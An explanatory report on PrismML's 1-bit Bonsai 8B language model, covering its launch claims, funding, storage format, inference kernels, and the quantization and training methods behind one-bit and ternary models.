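# PrismML's 1-bit Bonsai 8B language model

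## What PrismML announced and the ideas behind it

1-bit Bonsai 8B is a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, and it is small enough to run on a phone. The American company PrismML released it on 31 March 2026. Like other language models, it consists mostly of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, of which it has 8.2 billion. Models of this size usually store each weight in 16 bits (binary digits) and take up about 16 GB of memory. Bonsai 8B uses one bit per weight, plus a small overhead, and takes up 1.15 GB.

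In its press release, PrismML (2026) claimed that the model is 14 times smaller, 8 times faster and 4 to 5 times more energy efficient than other 16-bit models with 8 billion weights. The company also described it as competitive with the leading models of that class, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. PrismML's longer launch post, *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai*, explains the reasoning behind the product. The most capable models run in data centres, but many of their potential uses are on phones, laptops, vehicles and robots. A model that runs on the device can answer without a network connection, and the user's data can stay there. PrismML also expects savings in data centres, since a smaller model needs less hardware and power.

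PrismML released two smaller models on the same day, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. All three are free to download under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. Each comes in one file format for llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and another for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. Willison (2026), a developer, listed the download sizes the next day.

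| Model | Size according to PrismML | llama.cpp file | MLX file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.15 GB | 1.16 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 1-bit Bonsai 4B | 0.5 GB | 572 MB | 645 MB |
| 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 0.24 GB | 248 MB | 285 MB |

The MLX files are 12 to 15 percent larger than the others, so the 14-fold reduction applies to the llama.cpp version of the 8B model, while the reduction for the MLX version is closer to 13-fold. PrismML has since turned to larger models. It presented the latest in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* on 24 November 2026.

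### The company

PrismML grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Its chief executive, Babak Hassibi, is a professor of electrical engineering there, and he and his co-founders developed the mathematical techniques behind the models, according to the market research firm TrendForce. PrismML's *About us* page lists the other founders as Sahin Lale and Omead Pooladzandi, who head research together, and Reza Sadri, vice president for strategy. The company was founded in 2025, according to *蘋果洽談 PrismML 模型壓縮技術 強化 iPhone 裝置端 AI 應用* (林, 2026).

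*Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Caltech owns the patents and licenses them exclusively to PrismML. The models have an open licence, which lets anyone download, run and test the finished weights and build products on them. But the method that produced the weights is proprietary, so a competitor that wanted to compress its own model with it would have to negotiate with PrismML.

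PrismML's funding came from two venture capital firms, Khosla Ventures and Cerberus Ventures. The Wall Street Journal's Rosenbush, in *PrismML, which says its 1-bit LLM achieves radical compression without sacrificing performance*, put it at $16.25 million in "SAFE and seed funding". A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. Constantin gave the same sum but called it a seed round. Google and Caltech also gave compute grants, which provide free or subsidised time on their computers. PrismML trained Bonsai 8B on Google's v4 TPUs, chips that Google designs for machine learning.

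The press release includes endorsements from four people outside PrismML's management, all with some connection to the company. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested, predicted that AI's future would belong to "who can deliver the most intelligence per unit of energy and cost". Amir Salek, who once led Google's TPU programme, is at Cerberus Ventures, another investor. The computer scientist Ion Stoica appears in the release as a co-founder of the software company Databricks and a professor at Berkeley; PrismML also lists him as an adviser. Bill Jia is a vice president of engineering at Google, which supplied computing time. All four discuss what efficient models could do for the industry, and none reports a test of Bonsai 8B.

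### Weights, precision and memory

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each step takes a list of numbers, multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the inputs, the w values are the weights and y is one number in the output. A layer of the network repeats this sum thousands of times with different weights, and the next layer takes the results as its inputs. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on a great deal of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights store whatever the model learns about grammar, arithmetic or French history.

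A computer stores each of those values in a fixed number of bits. Finished models usually use a 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, which this report calls full precision. One bit holds the sign, five hold the scale of the number (roughly, where the point goes) and ten hold its digits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns, enough for about three significant decimal digits. Near 0.0173, for instance, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.000015 apart.

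The memory requirement follows directly. Sixteen bits are two bytes, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. The model card, PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit*, puts the exact count at 8.19 billion weights:

8.19 billion weights × 2 bytes = 16.38 GB

At one bit per weight, the same number of weights takes up 1.02 GB. The remaining 0.13 GB of Bonsai 8B stores shared scaling factors, which set the size of the two values a weight can take.

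A phone could keep a 16 GB file in its storage, but to run the model it has to hold the weights in working memory, because the processor goes through nearly all of them for every word or part of a word the model generates. Phone storage delivers a few gigabytes per second, so a model that read its weights from there would need several seconds for each word. Working memory is much faster, but phones have much less of it. *裝置端AI關鍵突破* (何, 2026) reports that the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro have 12 GB, and the operating system and other apps need a share. An 8-billion-weight model at full precision therefore does not fit in any iPhone's working memory, as PrismML pointed out at the launch. It does fit on a well-equipped laptop, and PrismML's demonstration ran such a model beside Bonsai 8B on a Mac with Apple's M4 Pro chip.

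Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits than it used in training. A 4-bit format has sixteen possible values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest one. A 1-bit format has only two. If they are +0.02 and −0.02, a weight of 0.0173 becomes 0.02, a fairly small change, but a weight of 0.003 also becomes 0.02, nearly seven times its original value. Billions of such errors pass from layer to layer and can ruin the output, so going from four bits to two and then to one is harder than the earlier reductions.

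Communications of the ACM lists quantization among the ways to shrink a finished model, along with pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Researchers were trying to run language models on personal hardware before PrismML. In 2024, researchers at Princeton and Stanford developed CALDERA, an algorithm that combines low-precision weights with a more compact way of representing large tables of numbers, to let people run language models on consumer graphics chips. Princeton Engineering's *leaner large language models could enable efficient local use phones and laptops* (2024) describes the work.

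### What happens when the model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word is usually one token, and a rare long word may be three or four. A model's speed is measured in tokens per second, and its energy use is measured per token.

Four kinds of component do the work:

- The **embeddings** are a table with a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up each token of the input there.
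- **Attention layers** let the list for one token take in information from the tokens before it, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings".
- **MLP layers** (for multilayer perceptron) transform the list for each token separately, and in most models they hold the majority of the weights.
- The **output head**, or LM head, converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from among the high scores.

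Bonsai 8B has 36 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. It shares this architecture with Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

All four components of Bonsai 8B have 1-bit weights. Developers of low-bit models often keep the embeddings and output head at higher precision because errors there can do particular harm, but PrismML emphasized that its model has no such "higher-precision escape hatches". Going by the counts on the model card, the embeddings and output head contain about 1.24 billion of the model's 8.19 billion weights. At 16 bits, they would occupy 2.5 GB, more than twice the size of the entire 1-bit model.

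A model answers a request in two phases. The first is prompt processing, in which it reads the whole input. All the tokens are already there, so the processor can work on many of them in parallel. It fetches a weight from memory once and applies it to hundreds of tokens, so the limit is usually how fast the chip can calculate. The second phase is token generation, in which the model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text before starting the next. Every token requires another pass through nearly all the weights, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory.

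A model's size affects its speed as well as its storage, because the device has to read the weights from memory for each token. A device that reads 100 GB per second can generate at most six or seven tokens per second with 16.4 GB of weights, however fast its processor is. With 1.15 GB, the limit rises to about ninety. Moving data also uses energy, so a smaller model tends to use less per token.

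Besides its weights, the model keeps a KV cache in memory, which stores the attention layers' results for all earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, and shrinking the weights doesn't shrink it. Bonsai 8B accepts up to 65,536 tokens, so with long documents the cache can take up much more memory than the weights.

### Questions the launch raises

PrismML's press release contains two versions of its claim to be first. The headline reads "World's First 1-Bit AI Model", while the text below it describes the first commercially viable 1-bit large language models. The headline is wrong as written, since Microsoft researchers published BitNet, a 1-bit design for language models, in 2023. The narrower claim is harder to judge because "commercially viable" has no agreed test. Whether Bonsai 8B deserves the description depends on how good it is and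 how good the earlier 1-bit models were.

How much ability survives the compression is also less clear than the announcement suggests. According to the press release, PrismML cut memory and computation "without sacrificing reasoning performance". In the launch post's benchmark table, however, Bonsai 8B averages about nine points less than Qwen3-8B, though it beats Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the one competitor named in the press release. Hassibi was more guarded when he discussed the company's compressed models with CNBC in July. Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB* reports that he acknowledged a loss of a few percentage points in overall accuracy and said that factual knowledge suffers sooner than reasoning or coding. That would matter to anyone who wants to use such a model to look up facts offline on a phone.

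All three headline ratios compare Bonsai 8B with 16-bit models, but people who run language models on their own laptops commonly use 4-bit builds. At four bits each, 8.19 billion weights take up 4.1 GB. Real 4-bit builds are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and often keep some layers at higher precision. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts a good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-weight model at 18 GB, a third of its 54 GB at full precision. By the same ratio, an 8.19-billion-weight model that takes 16.4 GB at 16 bits would shrink to about 5.5 GB, which can fit in the memory of a 12 GB phone. Bonsai 8B is roughly four to five times smaller than such a build, instead of fourteen. That is still a large difference, but someone choosing between them would have to weigh it against whatever accuracy the 4-bit build retains. A full-precision model with far fewer weights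 is another option for the same space.

PrismML also did not specify in its press release which device or phase of processing its claim of 8 times faster refers to. A gain in token generation may not carry over to prompt processing, where memory is seldom the limit. Even in generation, the fact that a model 14 times smaller runs only 8 times faster implies that other work takes up part of the time. PrismML attributes the gains mainly to the smaller memory footprint and says that its software does not yet fully exploit the 1-bit structure of the weights in the calculation. In principle, that structure could allow additions to replace most multiplications, since multiplying by plus or minus one only keeps or flips a sign. The company estimates that chips designed for this could improve speed and energy use by up to another factor of ten, but it took all its launch measurements on ordinary commercial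 hardware.

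## How a weight is stored in one bit

Bonsai 8B has its weights in groups of 128. For each group, the file holds 128 bits, one per weight, and a single FP16 number, the group scale. The bit gives a weight's sign and the scale gives its size. If b is the bit and s is the scale, the weight the model uses is

w = s(2b − 1)

Each group of 128 weights has its own scale, s. A bit of 1 gives a weight of +s and a bit of 0 gives −s, so the weights in a group differ only in sign. A weight can be zero only if its whole group is, so the model cannot drop an individual irrelevant input from a sum.

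The example below uses a group of eight weights instead of 128. Positive weights get a 1 and negative weights a 0. The scale is the average absolute value of the eight weights, 0.0155. Once the signs are fixed, this scale minimizes the total squared error. The inputs in the last column are arbitrary.

| Original weight | Bit | Weight used | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0173 | 1 | 0.0155 | 2 |
| −0.0042 | 0 | −0.0155 | 1 |
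| 0.0310 | 1 | 0.0155 | 3 |
| −0.0226 | 0 | −0.0155 | −1 |
| 0.0030 | 1 | 0.0155 | 4 |
| 0.0118 | 1 | 0.0155 | 1 |
| −0.0275 | 0 | −0.0155 | 1 |
| −0.0066 | 0 | −0.0155 | 2 |

Multiplying each input by its original weight and adding the products gives 0.1291. With the 1-bit weights the sum is 0.1085, which is 16 percent too low. The weight of 0.0310 has shrunk by half and the weight of 0.0030 has grown fivefold, and a program cannot recover the original values from the file. PrismML has not disclosed how it chooses the signs and scales, so this example uses the simplest rule.

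### From bits to gigabytes

The version of Bonsai 8B for llama.cpp uses that program's file format, GGUF, and a weight format called Q1_0. Each group of 128 weights takes up 18 bytes. Independent code for reading these files, oxibonsai_core's *tensor.rs*, shows that the first two bytes store the scale and the other sixteen hold eight signs each. The eight bits in the example would fill one byte, 00110101, with the first weight's bit on the right. At full precision, a group needs 256 bytes, 14.2 times as many, which is the source of PrismML's claim that the model is 14 times smaller.

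The same calculation in bits per weight spreads the 16 bits of the scale over the group:

1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per weight

8.19 billion weights × 1.125 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.15 GB

ikawrakow (2026), in *Bonsai support (AVX2, generic)*, arrived at the same 1.125 bits when adding the format to a separate version of llama.cpp, and described the Bonsai models as "true 1-bit models". The developer also thought the packing of the bits "not optimal". The download is slightly larger than the weights alone. According to Hagwell's *Bonsai-8B-gguf*, a copy of PrismML's card for this version, the table of tokens and other metadata add 6.6 MB, which brings the file to 1.16 GB.

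The group size is a compromise. With groups of 32, the scales would follow the original weights more closely, but storage would rise to 1.5 bits per weight and the model would take up 1.54 GB. A single scale for a whole layer would add almost no storage, but every weight in the layer would then have the same magnitude.

Apple's MLX software needs more space for the same model because its general format stores two FP16 numbers per group, a scale and a bias. It computes each weight as

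w = scale × b + bias

This formula can produce any two values, such as −0.01 and +0.03. Bonsai's two values always mirror each other, so PrismML sets the MLX scale to 2s and the bias to −s. In the example, the scale would be 0.031 and the bias −0.0155. A bit of 0 then gives −0.0155 and a bit of 1 gives +0.0155, exactly as before. The second number adds another 16 bits to each group:

1 + 32/128 = 1.25 bits per weight

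8.19 billion weights × 1.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.28 GB

The additional 0.13 GB is redundant because a program could calculate the bias from the scale. zk0hf checked this on PrismML's later 27-billion-weight model in *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit vision4bit*. The bias was exactly minus half the MLX scale in all 210 million groups, and leaving out the biases would save 0.42 GB. PrismML's developer khosravipasha acknowledged in *Add 1-bit affine quantization support (Metal)* that a scale-only mode could save memory, and listed it as future work.

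The bits themselves have no such redundancy. zk0hf ran two strong general-purpose compression programs on 67 MB of them, and neither made the data any smaller. Plus and minus signs were equally common, and no two sampled groups had the same pattern. To get below one bit per weight, PrismML would have to discard more information.

### Which parts of the model are one-bit

In Bonsai 8B, as in Qwen3-8B, each of the 36 layers (the blocks described earlier) receives a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The attention part has 32 query heads, which each calculate in parallel how much the current token should draw on each earlier token. The earlier tokens' data comes from 8 key-value heads, each shared by four query heads, which keeps the KV cache small. The MLP part expands the list to 12,288 numbers and then reduces it back to 4,096. PrismML's documentation page *Bonsai 8B* gives the native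 context length as 16,384 tokens. A technique called YaRN extends this fourfold, to the maximum of 65,536, by rescaling the information about each token's position.

These dimensions determine where the weights are. Attention and MLP layers use large matrices of weights called projections, and the table below gives the total for all 36 layers.

| Component | Weights | At 16 bits | At 1.125 bits |
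|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.62 billion | 1.24 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Attention projections | 1.51 billion | 3.02 GB | 0.21 GB |
| MLP projections | 5.44 billion | 10.87 GB | 0.76 GB |
| Output head | 0.62 billion | 1.24 GB | 0.09 GB |

All four components are one-bit. The group scales and normalization parameters stay in higher precision, according to bopi-bot's *1-bit Bonsai 8B* (2026), a summary of PrismML's technical paper. Normalization keeps the numbers that pass between layers within a steady range, and it needs one parameter for each position in the list. Two such steps per layer add up to about 300,000 parameters in the whole model, or 0.6 MB at 16 bits. The term "1-bit" describes only how the model stores its weights, and the inputs that the weights multiply are not one-bit.

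Many models with a low-bit label are less uniform. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* gives two examples, both builds of Qwen3.6-27B. The "2-bit" build, IQ2_XXS, uses 2.8 bits per weight, and the "4-bit" build, Q4_K_XL, uses 5.2. The extra bits come from the scales and from sensitive components, such as the embeddings and attention projections, which stay at 4 to 8 bits.

These components are worth protecting from rounding errors. In most layers, each output is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel. The embeddings involve no sum, so their errors don't cancel this way. The model looks up a token's 4,096 numbers and passes them, errors included, to every later layer. One-bit storage reduces those numbers to 4,096 signs and 32 scales. The output head comes last, so no later layer can correct its mistakes, and a small error in two scores can change which token scores highest. Errors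 in the attention projections can make the model draw on the wrong earlier words.

But the exceptions take up a lot of space in a model this small. If Bonsai 8B kept its embeddings and output head at 16 bits and everything else at 1.125, it would need 3.5 GB, three times its actual size, and average 3.4 bits per weight. Storing those two components at 6 bits would still bring the total to 1.9 GB.

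PrismML's compression loses some accuracy, though its benchmark tables do not show how much of the loss comes from the one-bit embeddings. Keeping sensitive parts at higher precision does not guarantee a better model, either. In the tests that Neurohive reports, the IQ2_XXS build averaged 72.7 points at 9.4 GB, while PrismML's 1-bit version of the same 27B model averaged 76.1 at 3.9 GB. The makers of the two builds also chose the low-bit values differently, and PrismML's choice evidently made up for the lack of higher-precision parts.

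### Decoding the weights during the multiplication

Before a processor can multiply an input by a packed bit, it has to turn the bit into +s or −s, a step called dequantization. The simplest program would do this for the whole model at once, write 16.4 GB of FP16 weights to memory and run the model as usual. This would work on a computer with enough memory, but only the download would be smaller. PrismML offers an unpacked FP16 version for standard software that cannot read 1-bit weights.

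The 1-bit versions decode the weights inside the kernel, the small program that carries out a multiplication on the processor or graphics chip. The kernel loads a few packed blocks and expands their bits into full-size weights in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage. It multiplies these weights by the inputs, adds the products to a running total, and discards the weights without writing them to memory. For the next token, the kernel reads and decodes the packed blocks again.

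This adds some calculation but no further loss of accuracy. khosravipasha ran an 8-billion-weight 1-bit model twice, once with packed weights and once with the same weights expanded to FP16. The two runs agreed on the most likely next token 99.85 percent of the time when reading text, and at all 113 steps when generating it. The small differences come from rounding in the arithmetic.

Such kernels have to suit the model's dimensions. PrismML's first MLX kernel processed weights in batches of 2,048, which works for Bonsai 8B because its lists have 4,096 and 12,288 numbers, both multiples of 2,048. The 4B model's lists have 2,560 and 9,728 numbers, which are not multiples of 2,048. The kernel skipped the leftover weights at the end, and the model produced gibberish until khosravipasha added a step to handle them.

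Software support has been uneven. The main llama.cpp project accepted 1-bit kernels for CPUs and several kinds of GPU, according to PrismML's *Bonsai demo*. When khosravipasha first proposed the MLX kernels in February, an MLX maintainer doubted that the project should support them because even 2-bit models saw little use. He later reviewed the code for inclusion, but the standard version of MLX still rejected 1-bit files when zk0hf worked on the 27B model, so users had to install PrismML's modified version.

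PrismML's *Bonsai 8B AWQ 4 bit* describes a version of the model repacked in a common 4-bit format for server programs without 1-bit kernels. The format subtracts 8 from each stored number and multiplies the result by the scale, s, so PrismML stores +s as 9 and −s as 7 and leaves the other fourteen values unused. The conversion is exact, but each converted weight takes up four bits instead of one. The embeddings and output head stay at 16 bits because of a limitation in the server software, so the weights take up about 6 GB in total, roughly five times as much as in the 1-bit version.

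### Adding instead of multiplying

With only two values in a group, most of the multiplications are unnecessary. A program can add up the inputs whose bit is 1, subtract the inputs whose bit is 0, and multiply the result by the scale once. In the example, the first set of inputs adds up to 10 and the second to 3:

0.0155 × (10 − 3) = 0.1085

That takes one multiplication instead of eight, and a full group would need one instead of 128. At full precision, Bonsai 8B's layers and output head would perform about 7.6 billion multiplications by a weight for each token. This method would reduce them to about 59 million. The multiplications in attention that combine the tokens' data with each other would remain, because they don't involve weights.

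Most current chips can multiply and add in a single instruction, so skipping the multiplication saves no time on them. Their fastest circuits are also built for numbers in standard formats, usually of 4, 8 or 16 bits. On Intel and AMD processors, llama.cpp's fast kernel therefore expands each bit to an 8-bit +1 or −1 and then multiplies. llama.cpp also has a plain version of the kernel that only adds and subtracts, but it is much slower.

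khosravipasha's measurements show where the speed comes from instead. They give the time in microseconds that a Mac with an M4 Pro chip needs to apply one table of 11,008 by 4,096 weights.

| Tokens processed together | FP16 | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 110 | 72 | 46 |
| 32 | 841 | 433 | 438 | 430 |

Each reduction in weight size saves time when the kernel processes one token at a time, as in token generation. But when it processes 32 tokens together, as in prompt processing, arithmetic limits the speed, and the 1-bit kernel is no faster than the 4-bit one. It would be faster there too if the chip could take advantage of the simpler arithmetic.

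A chip with circuits for 1-bit weights could use adders in place of multipliers, which are larger and use more energy. PrismML estimated that such a chip could be up to ten times better, but it gave no supporting design or simulation, and no such chip was available at the launch. For token generation on similar memory, that figure looks too high. On the M4 Pro, PrismML measured 16 tokens per second for an FP16 model and 131 for the MLX version of Bonsai 8B. If memory speed were the only limit, weights 12.8 times smaller would allow about 205. Even if arithmetic took no time, generation would be only about 1.6 times faster than it is now, and any further gain would require faster memory. Prompt processing and energy use have more room to improve.

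Chipmakers would also need a stable format to build for. PrismML has since replaced its 1-bit models with the Bonsai 2 family, whose ternary weights can also be zero. Adders would still be enough, because a zero weight only means skipping an input. But a chip that read only one-bit weights could not run PrismML's current models.

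## How a one-bit model is made

The file format defines how one-bit weights are stored, but a developer still has to choose 8.19 billion signs and 64 million scales. The simplest way is to take a trained model, keep the sign of every weight and compute the best scale for each group. A laptop can do this in minutes, but the resulting model produces nonsense. Researchers have published several better methods, but PrismML has not disclosed whether it uses any of them.

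### What plain rounding loses

Suppose a group has n weights, w₁ to wₙ, and rounding replaces each with +s or −s according to its sign. Each weight then changes by the difference between its absolute value and s. The total squared error is

E = Σ(|wᵢ| − s)² = Σwᵢ² − 2sΣ|wᵢ| + ns²

As a function of s, this is a parabola. Its slope is −2Σ|wᵢ| + 2ns, which is zero when

s = Σ|wᵢ| / n

The best scale is therefore the mean absolute value, as in the example with eight weights. With this scale the error comes to Σwᵢ² − ns². Dividing by Σwᵢ² gives it as a share of the weights' total squared size:

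E / Σwᵢ² = 1 − (mean of |w|)² / (mean of w²)

For the eight weights, that share is 30 percent. The weights of a large model usually follow something close to a bell curve centred on zero. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean of w² is σ², and the mean of |w| is

2 ∫₀^∞ w · e^(−w²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dw = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

The σ cancels, which leaves

1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363

Rounding to one bit thus loses about 36 percent, however widely the weights are spread, and no other scale would lose less. With the best placement of values, the loss falls to about 19 percent for three values, 12 percent for four (two bits) and 1 percent for sixteen (four bits).

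A squared error of 36 percent means the typical error is 60 percent as large as the typical weight. If the inputs to a layer are unrelated to each other, its outputs have the same ratio of noise to signal. Bonsai 8B's 36 layers contain 252 weight matrices, and each adds its own noise to the signal.

*Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) describes converting Qwen3-8B to ternary weights with a careful method. The result had a perplexity of 12.8 on a standard text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a score of 12.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.8 equally likely tokens. The team then accidentally ruined the model when they tried to save space by fitting a simpler ternary grid to the finished weights. The new weights were off by 50.5 percent, and perplexity rose to about 18,477.

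The signs may also be the less informative part of a weight. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) examined signs and magnitudes separately in several kinds of network, including language models. The signs looked statistically random, and most were the same as in the random weights from which training began. The magnitudes had more structure and were much easier to compress. Plain rounding keeps all the signs but replaces each group of 128 magnitudes with a single value, so it probably discards much of what the model learned.

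### Training with hidden weights

One remedy is to let the model adapt to one-bit weights while it trains. But ordinary training adjusts each weight in tiny steps, which is impossible when a weight has only two possible values. The sign function, which reduces each weight to one of those values, has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the usual calculation doesn't show which way to change the weight.

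Developers get around this by keeping two versions of every weight. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Store a hidden full-precision number for each weight.
2. Take the signs of the hidden numbers, multiply them by a scale, and run the network with these one-bit weights.
3. Measure the error and calculate how it would respond to a small change in each one-bit weight.
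4. Apply that change to the hidden number, as if the rounding had not happened.
5. Repeat with new data, and discard the hidden numbers at the end.

Step 4 is the straight-through estimator. It treats the slope of the rounding function as 1, although the true slope is 0. If x is the hidden number, g the calculated slope of the error and η the step size, the update is

x ← x − ηg, then w = s × sign(x)

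Suppose a weight's hidden value is 0.0030 and training lowers it by 0.0005 at each step. The network uses +s for the first six steps. At the seventh, the hidden value falls below zero and the weight flips to −s. Without a hidden value, a weight of +s, say 0.0155, would drop to 0.0150 and round back to 0.0155 at each step, so it would never change.

For a long time, the main argument for this estimator was that it worked in practice. Jeong and colleagues trace the idea back to the perceptron, an early single-layer network. They prove that in a small network with one trained layer of n binary weights, on the order of n² training examples are enough for the weights, averaged over training, to reach the right answer. If the examples contain errors, the weights repeatedly reach the right answer and then move away from it. The method also failed on inputs that did not follow a bell curve, but normalizing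 the inputs fixed this. Language models already normalize the inputs to each layer, which may help, but the proof covers only one trained layer and cannot guarantee much about a model with 36.

Matthieu Courbariaux, Yoshua Bengio and Jean-Pierre David published BinaryConnect in 2015, which used this approach to train image classifiers with binary weights. *Training wide residual networks for deployment using a single bit* (2018) applied it to larger image networks and gave each layer a fixed scale. Microsoft researchers brought it to language models in 2023 with BitNet. They subtracted each matrix's average from its weights, took the signs and used the mean absolute value as the scale, which is the formula derived above. They left the embeddings and output head at higher precision.

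In 2024, the same group's BitNet b1.58 added zero as a third value. In April 2025, Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, an open model with about 2 billion ternary weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens.

The BitNet models were trained from random weights, which takes a lot of computation. The hidden numbers take up at least as much memory as ordinary weights, so the model saves memory only once training ends. A developer can also start with the weights of a finished model and train it for a much shorter time. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released a ternary version of Llama 3 8B made this way. The further training used 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of the number used to train the original model.

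### Cancelling errors one weight at a time

Post-training quantization avoids a long training run by choosing more carefully which way to round each weight. In the eight-weight example, plain rounding made the sum 16 percent too low. It rounded the second weight from −0.0042 to −0.0155. Rounding that weight to +0.0155 instead would raise the sum to 0.1395, which is 8 percent off. This would move the weight further from its original value but bring the output closer to the correct one.

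A real layer has to work for many different inputs, so the method has to know which weights can make up for each other. Hassibi, PrismML's chief executive, helped to solve this problem long before language models. In 1993 he and David Stork published Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method for removing weights from a network. It deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. The adjustment depends on the Hessian, H, a table that describes how the error responds when any two weights change together. If weight q changes by e, the best change to the whole list of weights is

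δ = e × (column q of H⁻¹) / (entry q,q of H⁻¹)

When the method deletes a weight, e is minus that weight. The same formula works for quantization if e is a rounding error instead. GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues published in 2022, made this fast enough for large language models. It treats each layer separately and estimates H from the layer's inputs as the model processes sample text, called calibration data. GPTQ rounds the weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for each column's error.

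Suppose two weights are 0.003 and 0.006, the scale is 0.0155, and their inputs vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8. GPTQ rounds the first weight up to 0.0155, which adds 0.0125. To compensate, it subtracts 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.010 from the second, leaving −0.004, which rounds to −0.0155. Plain rounding would make both weights positive, and the average squared error in the output would be more than twice as large.

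GPTQ reduced a model with 175 billion weights to four bits per weight, and a related method, QuIP, reduced Llama 2 70B to two and three bits. One bit is harder because the errors are much larger, and by the time the program reaches the last columns of a matrix, it has few weights left to adjust.

### Imitating the original model

In distillation, the full-precision model serves as a teacher for the compressed one. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. The teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 6 percent, which also conveys that Sydney is a plausible mistake. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the compressed model's, training reduces

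Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the vocabulary. The sum is zero only when the two models agree on every token.

OneBit, a 2024 method, splits each matrix of a finished model into its signs, which become the binary weights, and two short lists of full-precision numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns. It then trains the result to imitate the original model. According to bopi-bot's summary of PrismML's technical paper, models like OneBit and BitNet b1.58 stay fluent but become unreliable at multi-step reasoning and using tools.

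The published methods can be combined. A developer could use error cancellation to find good initial signs, then train hidden weights with the straight-through estimator, using the original model as the teacher. PrismML may have used such a combination or something quite different.

### An open conversion of Qwen3-8B

Malik and colleagues tested a public method on Bonsai's base model, using a modest computer whose graphics card had 12 GB of memory. They calibrated with only 64 samples of text, each 2,048 tokens long. The algorithms came from TWLA, an existing method for ternary weights.

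The conversion first rotates the weight matrices, mixing the weights in a way that the program can undo exactly when the model runs. This spreads out unusually large values and makes the weights easier to round. Rotating all 252 matrices took 35 minutes.

Next, the program subtracts the average from each row of a block and sets a threshold at 0.75 times the mean absolute value of the result. Weights above the threshold become +1, those below minus the threshold become −1, and the rest become 0. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, this rule loses about 19 percent, which is almost the best possible with three values. The 3 to 4 percent of weights that matter most to the output get a second ternary number, which encodes the remaining error. The program then uses GPTQ's error cancellation to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded.

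The result averages 1.64 bits per converted weight, not counting the scales and offsets. The embeddings and output head stay at 16 bits. The team gave the original and converted models 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks.

| Test | Full precision | Ternary |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a given passage) | 86.2 | 83.8 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 66.8 | 60.6 |
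| ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) | 55.8 | 45.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Average of all eight tests | 72.4 | 64.6 |

The converted model did fairly well when the passage contained the answer but much worse when it had to recall facts. Hassibi described a similar pattern in PrismML's compressed models. Perplexity rose by 32 to 39 percent, depending on the text.

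Conversion reduced a smaller model's scores more. An earlier paper, *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026), reports that converting a model half the size lowered its average on a different selection of tests from 64.5 to 54.7. Malik, Devan and Mehra later gave both sizes the same tests and subtracted the score that guessing would earn. By this measure, the 8B model kept 78.5 percent of its ability and the 4B model kept 69.6 percent. They suspect that larger models have more redundancy, but two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

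Without the correction for guessing, the ternary 8B model retains 89 percent. Bonsai 8B also retains 89 percent of Qwen3-8B's average score on PrismML's launch benchmarks, though the tests are different, so the results aren't directly comparable. PrismML's tests included writing programs and solving maths problems step by step, where one mistake can spoil the whole answer. Bonsai also has only two values per weight, even in the embeddings. The open version takes up about 8.8 GB, nearly eight times as much as Bonsai. PrismML evidently has a better method than the one used for the ternary model, uses far more computing power on each conversion, or both.

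### Was Bonsai the first?

The original BitNet had binary weights, which are 1-bit even by PrismML's stricter definition, so the headline claim to the first 1-bit AI model is wrong. BinaryConnect had binary weights eight years before BitNet. Microsoft's researchers also call BitNet b1.58 a 1-bit model, though PrismML could object that it has three values per weight.

That leaves the narrower claim that Bonsai was the first commercially viable 1-bit language model. In an earlier version of the release, dated February and still containing the word "placeholders", PrismML (2026) instead called the model "production-ready" and reported a benchmark score of 72, compared with 74 for the best full-precision models of its size. At launch, the scores were 70.5 for Bonsai and 79.3 for Qwen3-8B.

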